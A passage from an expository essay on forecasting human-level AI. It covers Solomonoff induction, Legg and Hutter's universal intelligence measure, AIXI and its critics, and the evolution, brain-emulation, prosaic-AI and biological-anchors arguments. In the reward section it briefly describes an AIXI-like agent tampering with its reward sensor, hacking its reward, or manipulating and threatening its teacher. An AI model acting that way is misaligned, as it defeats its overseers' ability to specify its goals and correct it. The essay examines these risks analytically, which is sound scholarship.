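2. Give each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Run all the programs and discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. The probability that x comes next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output x next.

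If the shortest program for the even numbers takes 20 bits and the shortest for the longer formula takes 50, the method favours 10 over 58 by 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. If 58 does come next, the method discards the first rule and predicts from the programs that still fit.

The method comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the data really come from some computable process μ, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. That program is in the mixture. So, up to a constant factor, the probability M(x) that the mixture gives to any data x satisfies

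M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the predictor's total surprise at the data, in bits. Even over an infinite future, it exceeds the surprise of someone who knew the true process from the start by at most about K(μ) bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, then not knowing it adds at most about 1,000 bits of surprise in total.

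But no ordinary computer, however large, can run this method exactly. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can get closer and closer to the right probabilities, but there is no general way to work out how close it has come. Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs an infinite amount of computation, whereas Shannon's chess machine needs a finite amount, though an absurdly large one. A sceptic who doubted that any physical machine could reason from evidence could object that no such machine can run Solomonoff's method, an objection Poe could not have made to Shannon's.

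### Scoring an agent

Prediction is not enough, because an intelligent system also has to act. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

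Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
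- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ to the universal machine U.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It is always between 0 and 1.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A made-up example with only three environments shows how the sum works. The agent presses a left or right button ten times, and each press gives a reward of either 0.1 or 0. In the first environment, which has a 2-bit program, pressing left gives 0.1. In the second, which has a 3-bit program, pressing right gives 0.1. In the third, which has a 4-bit program, the first press always gives 0.1, and each later press does so if it differs from the one before. The weights are 2⁻², 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁴. The table gives each agent's V in each environment, followed by its Υ.

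| Agent | Left pays (weight 1/4) | Right pays (weight 1/8) | Change pays (weight 1/16) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.256 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.222 |
| Alternates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| Learns | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.419 |

The learner presses left first. If that press isn't rewarded, it presses right from then on. If the press is rewarded, the learner presses left again, and then either keeps pressing left or starts alternating, depending on whether the second press was rewarded. Its score is (1/4 × 1.0) + (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/16 × 0.9) ≈ 0.419. An agent that knew its environment in advance would score 0.4375.

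Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents under the full theory. Deep Blue ranks below a basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and has a small weight. They are less sure where people rank, but suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for human senses.

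Υ ranks agents without marking a human level on the scale, so even someone who could calculate it would have to find out what people score before using it as a success test for human-level AI. In practice, nobody can calculate it. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test.

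### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible Υ. On turn k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here a, o and r are the agent's actions, observations and rewards, subscripted by turn, and m is the last turn of its life. Each q is a program that might be running the agent's world. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, which means that q would produce exactly those observations and rewards if the agent took those actions.

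The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, which gives how likely a particular future is, given a particular series of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each Σ to the left averages over what the environment might do on one turn, and each max picks the agent's best action on that turn. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns, like the players in Shannon's tree. "Arg max" means the agent takes the action that achieves the maximum.

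In the three-environment example, AIXI would behave exactly like the learner. The weights start in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the first press earns a reward with probability 5/7 if it is left and 3/7 if it is right. If AIXI presses left and gets a reward, that rules out the second environment and leaves the other two at 4 : 1. It then presses left again, because that is 80% likely to earn a reward, and learns from the result which environment it is in. The agent explores and changes its mind because of the averaging, without being programmed to do either.

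### The argument that only efficiency is left

Hutter calls the theory "sound and complete", meaning that it contains no internal contradictions and leaves nothing unspecified once someone has chosen U and m. He also calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, in quotation marks, and adds that it is more of a formal definition than an algorithm. People who take the theory to settle the matter are making an argument like this:

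1. A problem is clear if someone can write down a procedure that would solve it on an unlimited computer.
2. The AI problem is to build an agent that does well in as wide a range of environments as possible.
3. No agent does better at that than AIXI.
4. Hutter has written AIXI down.
5. So the AI problem is clear, and all that remains is to solve it efficiently.

Critics have attacked every premise except the fourth.

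### The choice of universal machine

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on the universal machine U, so it depends on the choice of U. Legg and Hutter argue that the dependence is slight because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator to any K. They say this length is a small constant for reasonable machines.

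A small constant difference in K can still change the weights by a large factor, because each extra bit halves the weight. If a different machine describes the third environment in the button example in 2 bits and the first in 4, the score of the agent that always presses left drops from 0.256 to 0.088, taking it from second place to last, and the score of the agent that alternates rises to 0.344.

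In prediction, the data eventually correct a bad starting point because the predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of what it does. Suppose that in one world, pressing left gives a reward of 0.05 and pressing right gives 0.1. A second world, the trap, behaves the same way until the agent first presses right, and gives no reward from that press on. If the trap's program on U happens to be 3 bits shorter than the first world's, AIXI treats the trap as eight times as likely. Over ten presses, always pressing left yields 0.5 in either world, while always pressing right has an expected reward of 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. AIXI therefore always presses left. Even if the trap doesn't exist, AIXI's observations never correct the mistake, because the two worlds look identical until the agent presses right.

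Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved a general version of this in 2015. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI behave that way, as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of future reward from doing so. They also showed that, for every agent, no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had earlier proved this of AIXI, and it was one of the main arguments for AIXI's optimality, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent. It holds for every agent because, if two agents ever act differently, some computable environment leads them to the point where they differ and then rewards only one of them.

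A defender can reply that the bad machines are contrived, since someone who wrote AIXI in an ordinary programming language would be unlikely to make imaginary traps more probable than everything else. That seems right, but it means that the choice of U, not the formula, builds in some of the sensible expectations about the world that evolution gave people. Premise 3 is therefore true only relative to a choice that the theory leaves to the programmer.

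*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the simplicity weighting altogether. Legg and Hutter defend the weighting on the grounds that people already treat using Occam's razor as intelligent, since intelligence tests accept 10 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The tests are good evidence of what people mean by "intelligent", but weaker evidence that simple explanations are usually true.

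### An agent outside its own world

AIXI receives observations and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can alter the agent itself. Real machines are part of the world they act on, so they can run out of power or drop an anvil on the computer that runs them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask what would replace Solomonoff's method for an agent inside its environment. The replacement would have to consider only worlds that contain the agent, and they knew of no formal way to describe the set of such worlds. AIXI can't consider a world that contains an exact copy of itself, since all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't. According to *Unbounded analysis*, once the separation between agent and world is imperfect, nobody has a solution even for an unlimited computer.

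Hutter's reply is partly practical. He imagines a robot controlled by AIXI and concedes that without a teacher it would run out of battery, because it starts out knowing nothing. But he argues that young animals need protection too, and that AIXI could learn from fairly crude teaching.

I doubt this objection is a reason for a later forecast. Today's language models write software and prove theorems, though nobody solved the problem of the embedded agent before building them. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say that people might build generally intelligent systems before they understand reliable reasoning well enough to make those systems safe, and that application has often come before theory.

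### Where the reward comes from

AIXI maximises a numerical reward that comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter chose this design to keep the theory general, because a reward can stand for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else that can be scored. But many things people want don't come with a ready-made way to score them.

MIRI, a research institute that works on the safety of advanced AI, gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" is defined exactly here as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yet MIRI's researchers didn't know how to write the program. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output observations and rewards. The agent never looks inside them, so it can't find and count the carbon atoms.

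An engineer could install a sensor that detects diamond and rewards AIXI accordingly. But AIXI would have a reason to tamper with the sensor if that brought more reward than making diamonds. MIRI therefore says that the theory solves problems such as answering questions about pictures only if the questions and scores come from an indestructible box. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things AIXI might do, but he thinks it probably wouldn't "take drugs" by hacking its own reward, because dying early would reduce its total reward.

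Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the AI problem is. If the problem is to do well at tasks that someone else marks, as in an examination, then it is clear, because AIXI's reward is the mark. But if the problem is to build a machine that does what people want in the world, somebody still has to specify what the r in the formula stands for, which makes it rather like the chess philosopher's symbol for goodness. Most of the definitions behind current forecasts are closer to the examination, since a system meets them if people judge that it can do a job as well as a professional.

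### Sorting a list by trying every order

A programmer can sort a list by generating every possible order until one is sorted. A deck of 52 playing cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A practical method such as merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs fewer than 300 comparisons. The first program is only a loop and a test for success, with no merging, so writing it teaches the programmer almost nothing about how to sort cards.

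This is a serious objection to the first premise. As Minsky observed, blind search solves any problem that has a mechanical success test, so a solution that assumes an unlimited computer may only restate the test. Such solutions are usually less instructive than the chess example suggests. Practical chess programs search a smaller version of Shannon's tree, but nobody has shown that a practical mind would be a smaller version of AIXI.

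The theory's defenders have a reasonable answer, but it concedes that more than efficiency is left, at least if "efficiency" means routine engineering. Soares and Fallenstein argue that trees and backtracking are the conceptual tools of computer chess, and that a programmer who lacked them would struggle to explain why any shortcut should work. MIRI says that the purpose of a solution in principle is to find such tools, and that nobody intends to run it. The character who defends Solomonoff in Arbital's dialogue explicitly denies that "the rest is a matter of mere lowly efficiency". On this view, AIXI removes one kind of confusion but leaves open how many new ideas a practical system needs.

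### What a scaled-down AIXI can do

Hutter's first computable version of AIXI considers only programs up to a set length and stops each one after a set number of steps. It still needs far too much computation to run in practice. A 1,000-bit program is only big enough to store 125 letters of text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ such programs, far more than Shannon's 10¹²⁰.

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a version that runs on real computers. It uses a family of simple models in place of all programs. These models predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and a technique from data compression combines them. The version also samples possible futures at random, spending more time on the promising ones, instead of searching them all. This method had already worked well in programs for Go. Hutter reports that a single agent of this kind learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man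 and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

This answered the complaint that the theory could never lead to a working program, but it was a very small step towards general intelligence. The impressive guarantee of Solomonoff's method depends on the true process being in the mixture, and a mixture of models that use only recent bits leaves out nearly every interesting process.

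Hutter thought it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s, and he hoped that a variant of this agent would do it. In 2015 DeepMind published an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games, many of them about as well as a human tester. That algorithm used a neural network and a learning rule from the 1980s rather than an approximation of AIXI.

### From a solution in principle to a date

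The theory may still have influenced the field's timing. According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI. A forecaster can similarly treat the theory as evidence that general intelligence is not too mysterious to describe mathematically. If it were that mysterious, a forecaster might want to allow for a delay of about a century, like the one between Poe and Shannon.

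It is much harder to predict from such a solution when a practical program will follow. Shannon's exhaustive search, described in 1950, solves both chess and Go in principle. Deep Blue's chess victory came 47 years later, but a program first beat one of the world's best Go players after 66 years, in 2016. The unlimited solution was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Hutter first described AIXI in 2000, and adding the 47-year chess gap gives 2047. AI researchers also put an even chance on high-level machine intelligence by that year, but the match is a coincidence.

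The formulas don't account for resources. K(μ) measures the length of a program but not how long it takes to run, so a short program counts as simple even if it would run for billions of years. Legg and Hutter left running time out of their definition on purpose, because they thought efficiency was a practical matter and not part of what intelligence means. For a usable test, they suggest complexity measures that also count running time. Even such a test would only score an existing agent, and wouldn't estimate the money, computing power or ideas needed to build a better one. Hutter expected the theory to speed up progress, but he also wrote that predicting the rate of progress is "virtually impossible".

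## Routes that would not require understanding intelligence

Builders wouldn't need a formula for intelligence if they could set up a process that produces it. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent animals to birds, bats and insects, which proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane. But people had watched birds for thousands of years without learning from them how to build an aeroplane or what one would cost, so nobody could have used birds to predict when the first aeroplane would fly.

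A forecaster has to distinguish three claims about human-level AI: that a route to it exists, that people know the route, and that they have the resources to follow it. Arguments from evolution, the brain and today's learning methods don't require a theory of intelligence, but they don't all establish the same claim.

### Evolution as a blind search

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the evolutionary argument like this:

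1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So they will, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, so even the conclusion is a loose forecast. He supports premise 2 by arguing that evolution has no foresight, so if it can produce intelligence, engineers who can plan should be able to do so much faster.

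*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two readings of premise 2. One is that the problem must be fairly easy, since a blind process solved it, so clever engineers will solve it too. This reading requires some confidence in engineers, and someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need evolution as evidence. The other is that engineers will run an artificial version of evolution on computers, which requires enough computing power. Both readings require that evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck.

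### Whether Earth was lucky

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't seem to tell us whether it evolves rarely or often on planets that have life. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether this happened on almost every such planet or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Philosophers disagree about whether this objection works, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room. The question is what each person should believe about how the coin landed before looking at the number.

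One answer is that heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes in a room either way. This follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The objection then succeeds, because every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence. The other answer is that tails is a hundred times as likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people who could be asking the question. This follows from adding the *self-indication assumption*, that a hypothesis is more likely if more observers would exist under it. If that is right, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily.

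The second answer preserves the evolutionary argument, but it would also lead someone who was equally confident in the easy and hard hypotheses to think the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely, without looking at any fossils. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable, so they also ask what the fossils show if the first answer is right.

Observers are bound to find that every step needed to produce them happened on their planet, but not that any step happened more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food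 out of a tube. This is good evidence that the evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with simple nerves isn't extremely improbable.

This argument doesn't cover the whole evolution of intelligence. The worm already had neurons, which evolved only once, so their evolution could have required luck. The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence could also have required luck, because it too has happened only once. But one case isn't strong evidence of difficulty, since the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, as humans have by taking over the planet. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't be scaled up, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence.

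The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence required only a few hard steps, meaning steps that would each usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If n such steps must happen in a row, then on the rare planets where they all happen in time, the chance that they have finished by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.2, so about a fifth of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, only about one in three billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

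The same timing also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, since it would then probably have appeared sooner. Earth may well have been lucky, but much of the luck could have been in steps that engineers can skip, such as the evolution of the cell.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Even if the evolution of intelligence on Earth wasn't lucky, simulating it would take an enormous amount of computing. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ animal neurons are alive at any time. Simulating them over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were.

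The fastest supercomputer when the paper was written reached 10¹⁶. Computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have brought them only to the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could also design a series of gradually harder intelligence tests instead of relying on natural environments to select for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether such savings would come to five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and their estimates of the computation required already span thirteen.

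Evolution is strong evidence that a route exists. People know that route in outline, since they understand variation and selection and can program both, but the argument doesn't show that they have the resources to follow it.

### Copying a brain

Another route that doesn't require a theory of intelligence is to copy something that is already intelligent. Chalmers's version of this argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. An emulation here is a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to roughly reproduce the person's behavior.

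Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the standard account of what this would involve. It doesn't require anyone to know how a brain manages to think, but it does require a good understanding of how the parts work. An emulator would need to measure or infer at least:

- which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions between them)
- whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly
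- how each type of neuron responds to the signals it receives
- how synapses change with experience, since otherwise the copy couldn't learn
- the effects of hormones and other chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse.

The emulation would also need a body, or a simulated one, to give it something to see and do.

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom, drawing on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, estimate that simulating a very simple neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating all of them would take roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with the simple model or 10¹⁷ with the realistic one. The largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. A still more detailed model would need a thousand to ten thousand times as much computing power as the electrically realistic one,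 which would put it out of reach for now.

Measurement is much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the fly's wiring. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. They gave every neuron the same basic electrical properties, so wiring alone evidently explains a good deal of simple behaviour. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, along with recordings of activity in about 75,000 of its neurons.

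These were big advances, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. An emulation also requires more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2025 nobody had used it to reproduce everything the worm does.

If the brain is a machine, copying it is a route to human-level AI, and people can list the steps. They can't yet carry out most of them at the scale of a human brain, so it is too early to say what the whole job would cost. Chalmers also notes that this route might stop at the human level, because copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy smarter than the original.

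### Prosaic AI

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people might build what he called *prosaic AI*, a system that matches human behaviour without depending on any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network could plausibly reproduce the quick judgements people make without reflection, and that simple additions such as memory might extend it to slower thinking. Some form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, could then train the combined system.

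The argument for expecting prosaic AI can be put this way:

1. Existing learning methods produce more capable systems when people give them more computing power and data.
2. Human-level AI needs no ability that these methods can't reach in this way.
3. People can supply enough computing power and data.
4. So existing methods will lead to human-level AI.

A lot of evidence supports premise 1, including the scaling laws that relate a model's computing power to its performance. The dispute is mostly about premise 2. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, thinks important ideas are missing.

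By 2010, the basic method behind today's language models, training neural networks by backpropagation, was already over twenty years old and mostly needed to be scaled up. Yet Chalmers wrote that year that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander counts only two sharp changes of pace since then. Around 2010 developers began to increase the size of their training runs much faster, and around 2024 they found that models could do longer tasks if they used more computing power to think before answering. The 2024 change was a real discovery, but it relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which Christiano had already named as an ingredient.

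This record makes premise 2 more likely but doesn't prove it, because there may still be some ability that the method will never reach. If the argument is right, prosaic AI differs from the other two proposals in that people already know the route well enough to be following it, and the remaining question is how much more they must spend to reach human-level AI.

### How much training a brain is worth

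In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to answer that question for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but she estimated the computing power transformative AI would need from a comparison with the human brain.

She put the brain's processing at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. One way to get a figure of this size is to multiply the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by the 0.1 to 2 signals each receives per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

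That is the cost of running the model. The cost of training it is much less certain, and Cotra used six "anchors" to estimate it, each based on a different comparison:

| Anchor | What the training is compared with | Median FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A large network learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
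| Genome | A search over designs as compact as human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A large network learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A large network learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

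The two extremes are the easiest to work out. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a growing brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more practice than people do, and then ruled out amounts that developers had already tried. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one performed 10⁴ FLOP per second, like a nematode worm. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

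The "horizon" in the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take a year when it runs a company. The medium estimate is roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, times eight hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) per training sample, times 10¹⁴ samples. If each sample took a year, the same number would take a thousand times more computation. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

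### From an amount of computing to a year

Cotra converts one of these amounts of computing into a date using three trends: computing gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years and that spending doubles every two years after 2025. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years.

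Here is a simplified version of the calculation for that anchor, supposing that someone spends $1 billion on a single training run in 2025.

1. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. After two halvings of the price, it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025.
2. So $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.
3. The requirement in 2020 is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Five years of better algorithms divide it by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, leaving 5.3 × 10³³.
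4. The requirement is then about 13 million times what the developer can afford, a gap of 23.7 doublings.
5. Each year closes 1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.4 doublings of the gap.
6. 23.7 / 1.4 ≈ 17 years, so the developer can afford the training run in about 2042.

Using the evolution anchor instead makes the compute requirement over three million times larger but delays the date by only about fifteen years, to 2057. When available compute grows exponentially, even a huge error in the requirement changes the date by a limited number of years.

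The trends can't continue forever, so Cotra capped them. Spending on a training run stops growing at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, computing becomes at most a million times cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. These limits hardly affect the 2042 date but would delay the evolution anchor by decades.

Cotra's full calculation used a range of possible requirements around each anchor and combined the results using the weights. According to Epoch AI, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor.

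### Whether the anchors constrain anything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His main objection was that a brain and an AI can do the same job while using computation in completely different ways, so the amount one uses tells us little about how much the other needs. For example, if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person who spends five minutes on a long multiplication uses 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a computer needs only a handful.

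Yudkowsky also expected a change of method that a steady trend in efficiency would not capture. Nobody in 1900 could build an aeroplane by spending more on known methods, but by 1920 aeroplanes were common. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He expected AI well before Cotra's median, and Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

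Defenders replied that he had misunderstood what the anchors are for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation where Cotra worked, summed up this reply in the title of a post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one gigantic model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI. If people could afford to do even that by a certain date, a better method would only bring the date forward. Epoch AI therefore calls the result a "soft upper bound".

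This is a good answer to the claim that the anchors are useless, because an upper bound doesn't have to describe how anyone will build the AI. But it also partly supports Yudkowsky's point about the date. If the crude method has an even chance of becoming affordable by 2052, and better methods might come first, a forecaster's median should be earlier than 2052. Cotra agreed that, for this reason, the model was too pessimistic about later decades. She also thought it was too optimistic about the near future, because of obstacles such as regulation, and settled on a median of 2050.

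The evolution anchor's bound of 10⁴¹ operations may also be too low. It includes the computation in animals' brains but leaves out their environment, which a programmer would have to simulate. It also assumes that one run of evolution is enough. If human-level intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, someone could repeat all 10⁴¹ operations without producing it.

However, engineers have already done far better than evolution at some tasks. Cotra points out that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II* at a high level, used about 10²³ FLOP in training. All the animals in the evolution anchor together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. A hundredfold error in the anchor would therefore matter less than it seems, since few people would expect engineers to need close to the full amount.

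### What six years of data changed

Alexander's 2026 retrospective uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked some of Cotra's assumptions against measurements from 2020 to 2025. Her estimates of the price of computing and of how much companies would spend were close, which is impressive given how few people in 2020 expected today's data centres. She did not account for companies also running their training for longer.

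Her big mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. Combining all the factors, *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. (The rates in the calculation above imply only 2.6-fold, presumably because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

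Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't aim at it as directly as they could at a narrow, well-defined test. Later research pointed toward a faster rate instead, finding that efficiency improves more quickly on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy old ones, where researchers have already made most of the available gains.

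Changing only this rate in the simplified calculation shows how much it matters:

| How fast better algorithms reduce the requirement | Year the medium-horizon run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 2042 |
| Halves every 16 months | 2039 |
| Falls to a third every year | 2032 |

The last row also requires dropping the limit on how far algorithms can improve, since at that rate they would reach the full thousandfold improvement by 2026. Crox got a similar answer from a more detailed model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In 2023, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to Cotra's framework, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the measured growth rates, his model gives 2030.

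Alexander concludes that the original median "no longer seems plausible", which goes beyond the data. The measurements show that the growth rates were wrong, but only the arrival of transformative AI, or its failure to arrive, can show that the date was wrong too. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still put their median for a demanding version of AGI at 2050, even assuming that it comes this century. Someone could accept the corrected rates and still agree with the experts, if they thought that the anchors are too low or that computing power won't be enough.

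Yudkowsky's record in this comparison is mixed. The change of method he expected had not happened by early 2026, and the trends he distrusted were steady enough to be useful. But he had also said that the 2050s could be too late an estimate, either because existing methods would succeed sooner or because better ones would replace them. The first possibility now looks more likely than it did.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had argued that the seemingly complicated forecast depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned the algorithm estimate almost as an aside. Daniel Kokotajlo had replaced each number in the spreadsheet with one that seemed more accurate to him, and got a median of around 2030. His result shows that the framework could produce a much earlier date, but also that it left a lot of room for judgement.

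Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified the technical problem, which was that Cotra had allowed the compute requirement to vary over some eighteen orders of magnitude but had treated the growth rates as known. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as 2030. A millionfold error in the requirement would have moved the simplified date by about fourteen years, and the error in a single growth rate moved it by ten.

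## Arguments that no route exists

Some researchers argue that no route to human-level AI exists, or at least none that anyone could follow to the end. If they are right, forecasters should put most of the probability on "never" or on dates too distant to matter in practice. Their claim is hard to show because the argument has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet and define exactly what those methods are supposed to achieve.

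### Learning to behave like a person

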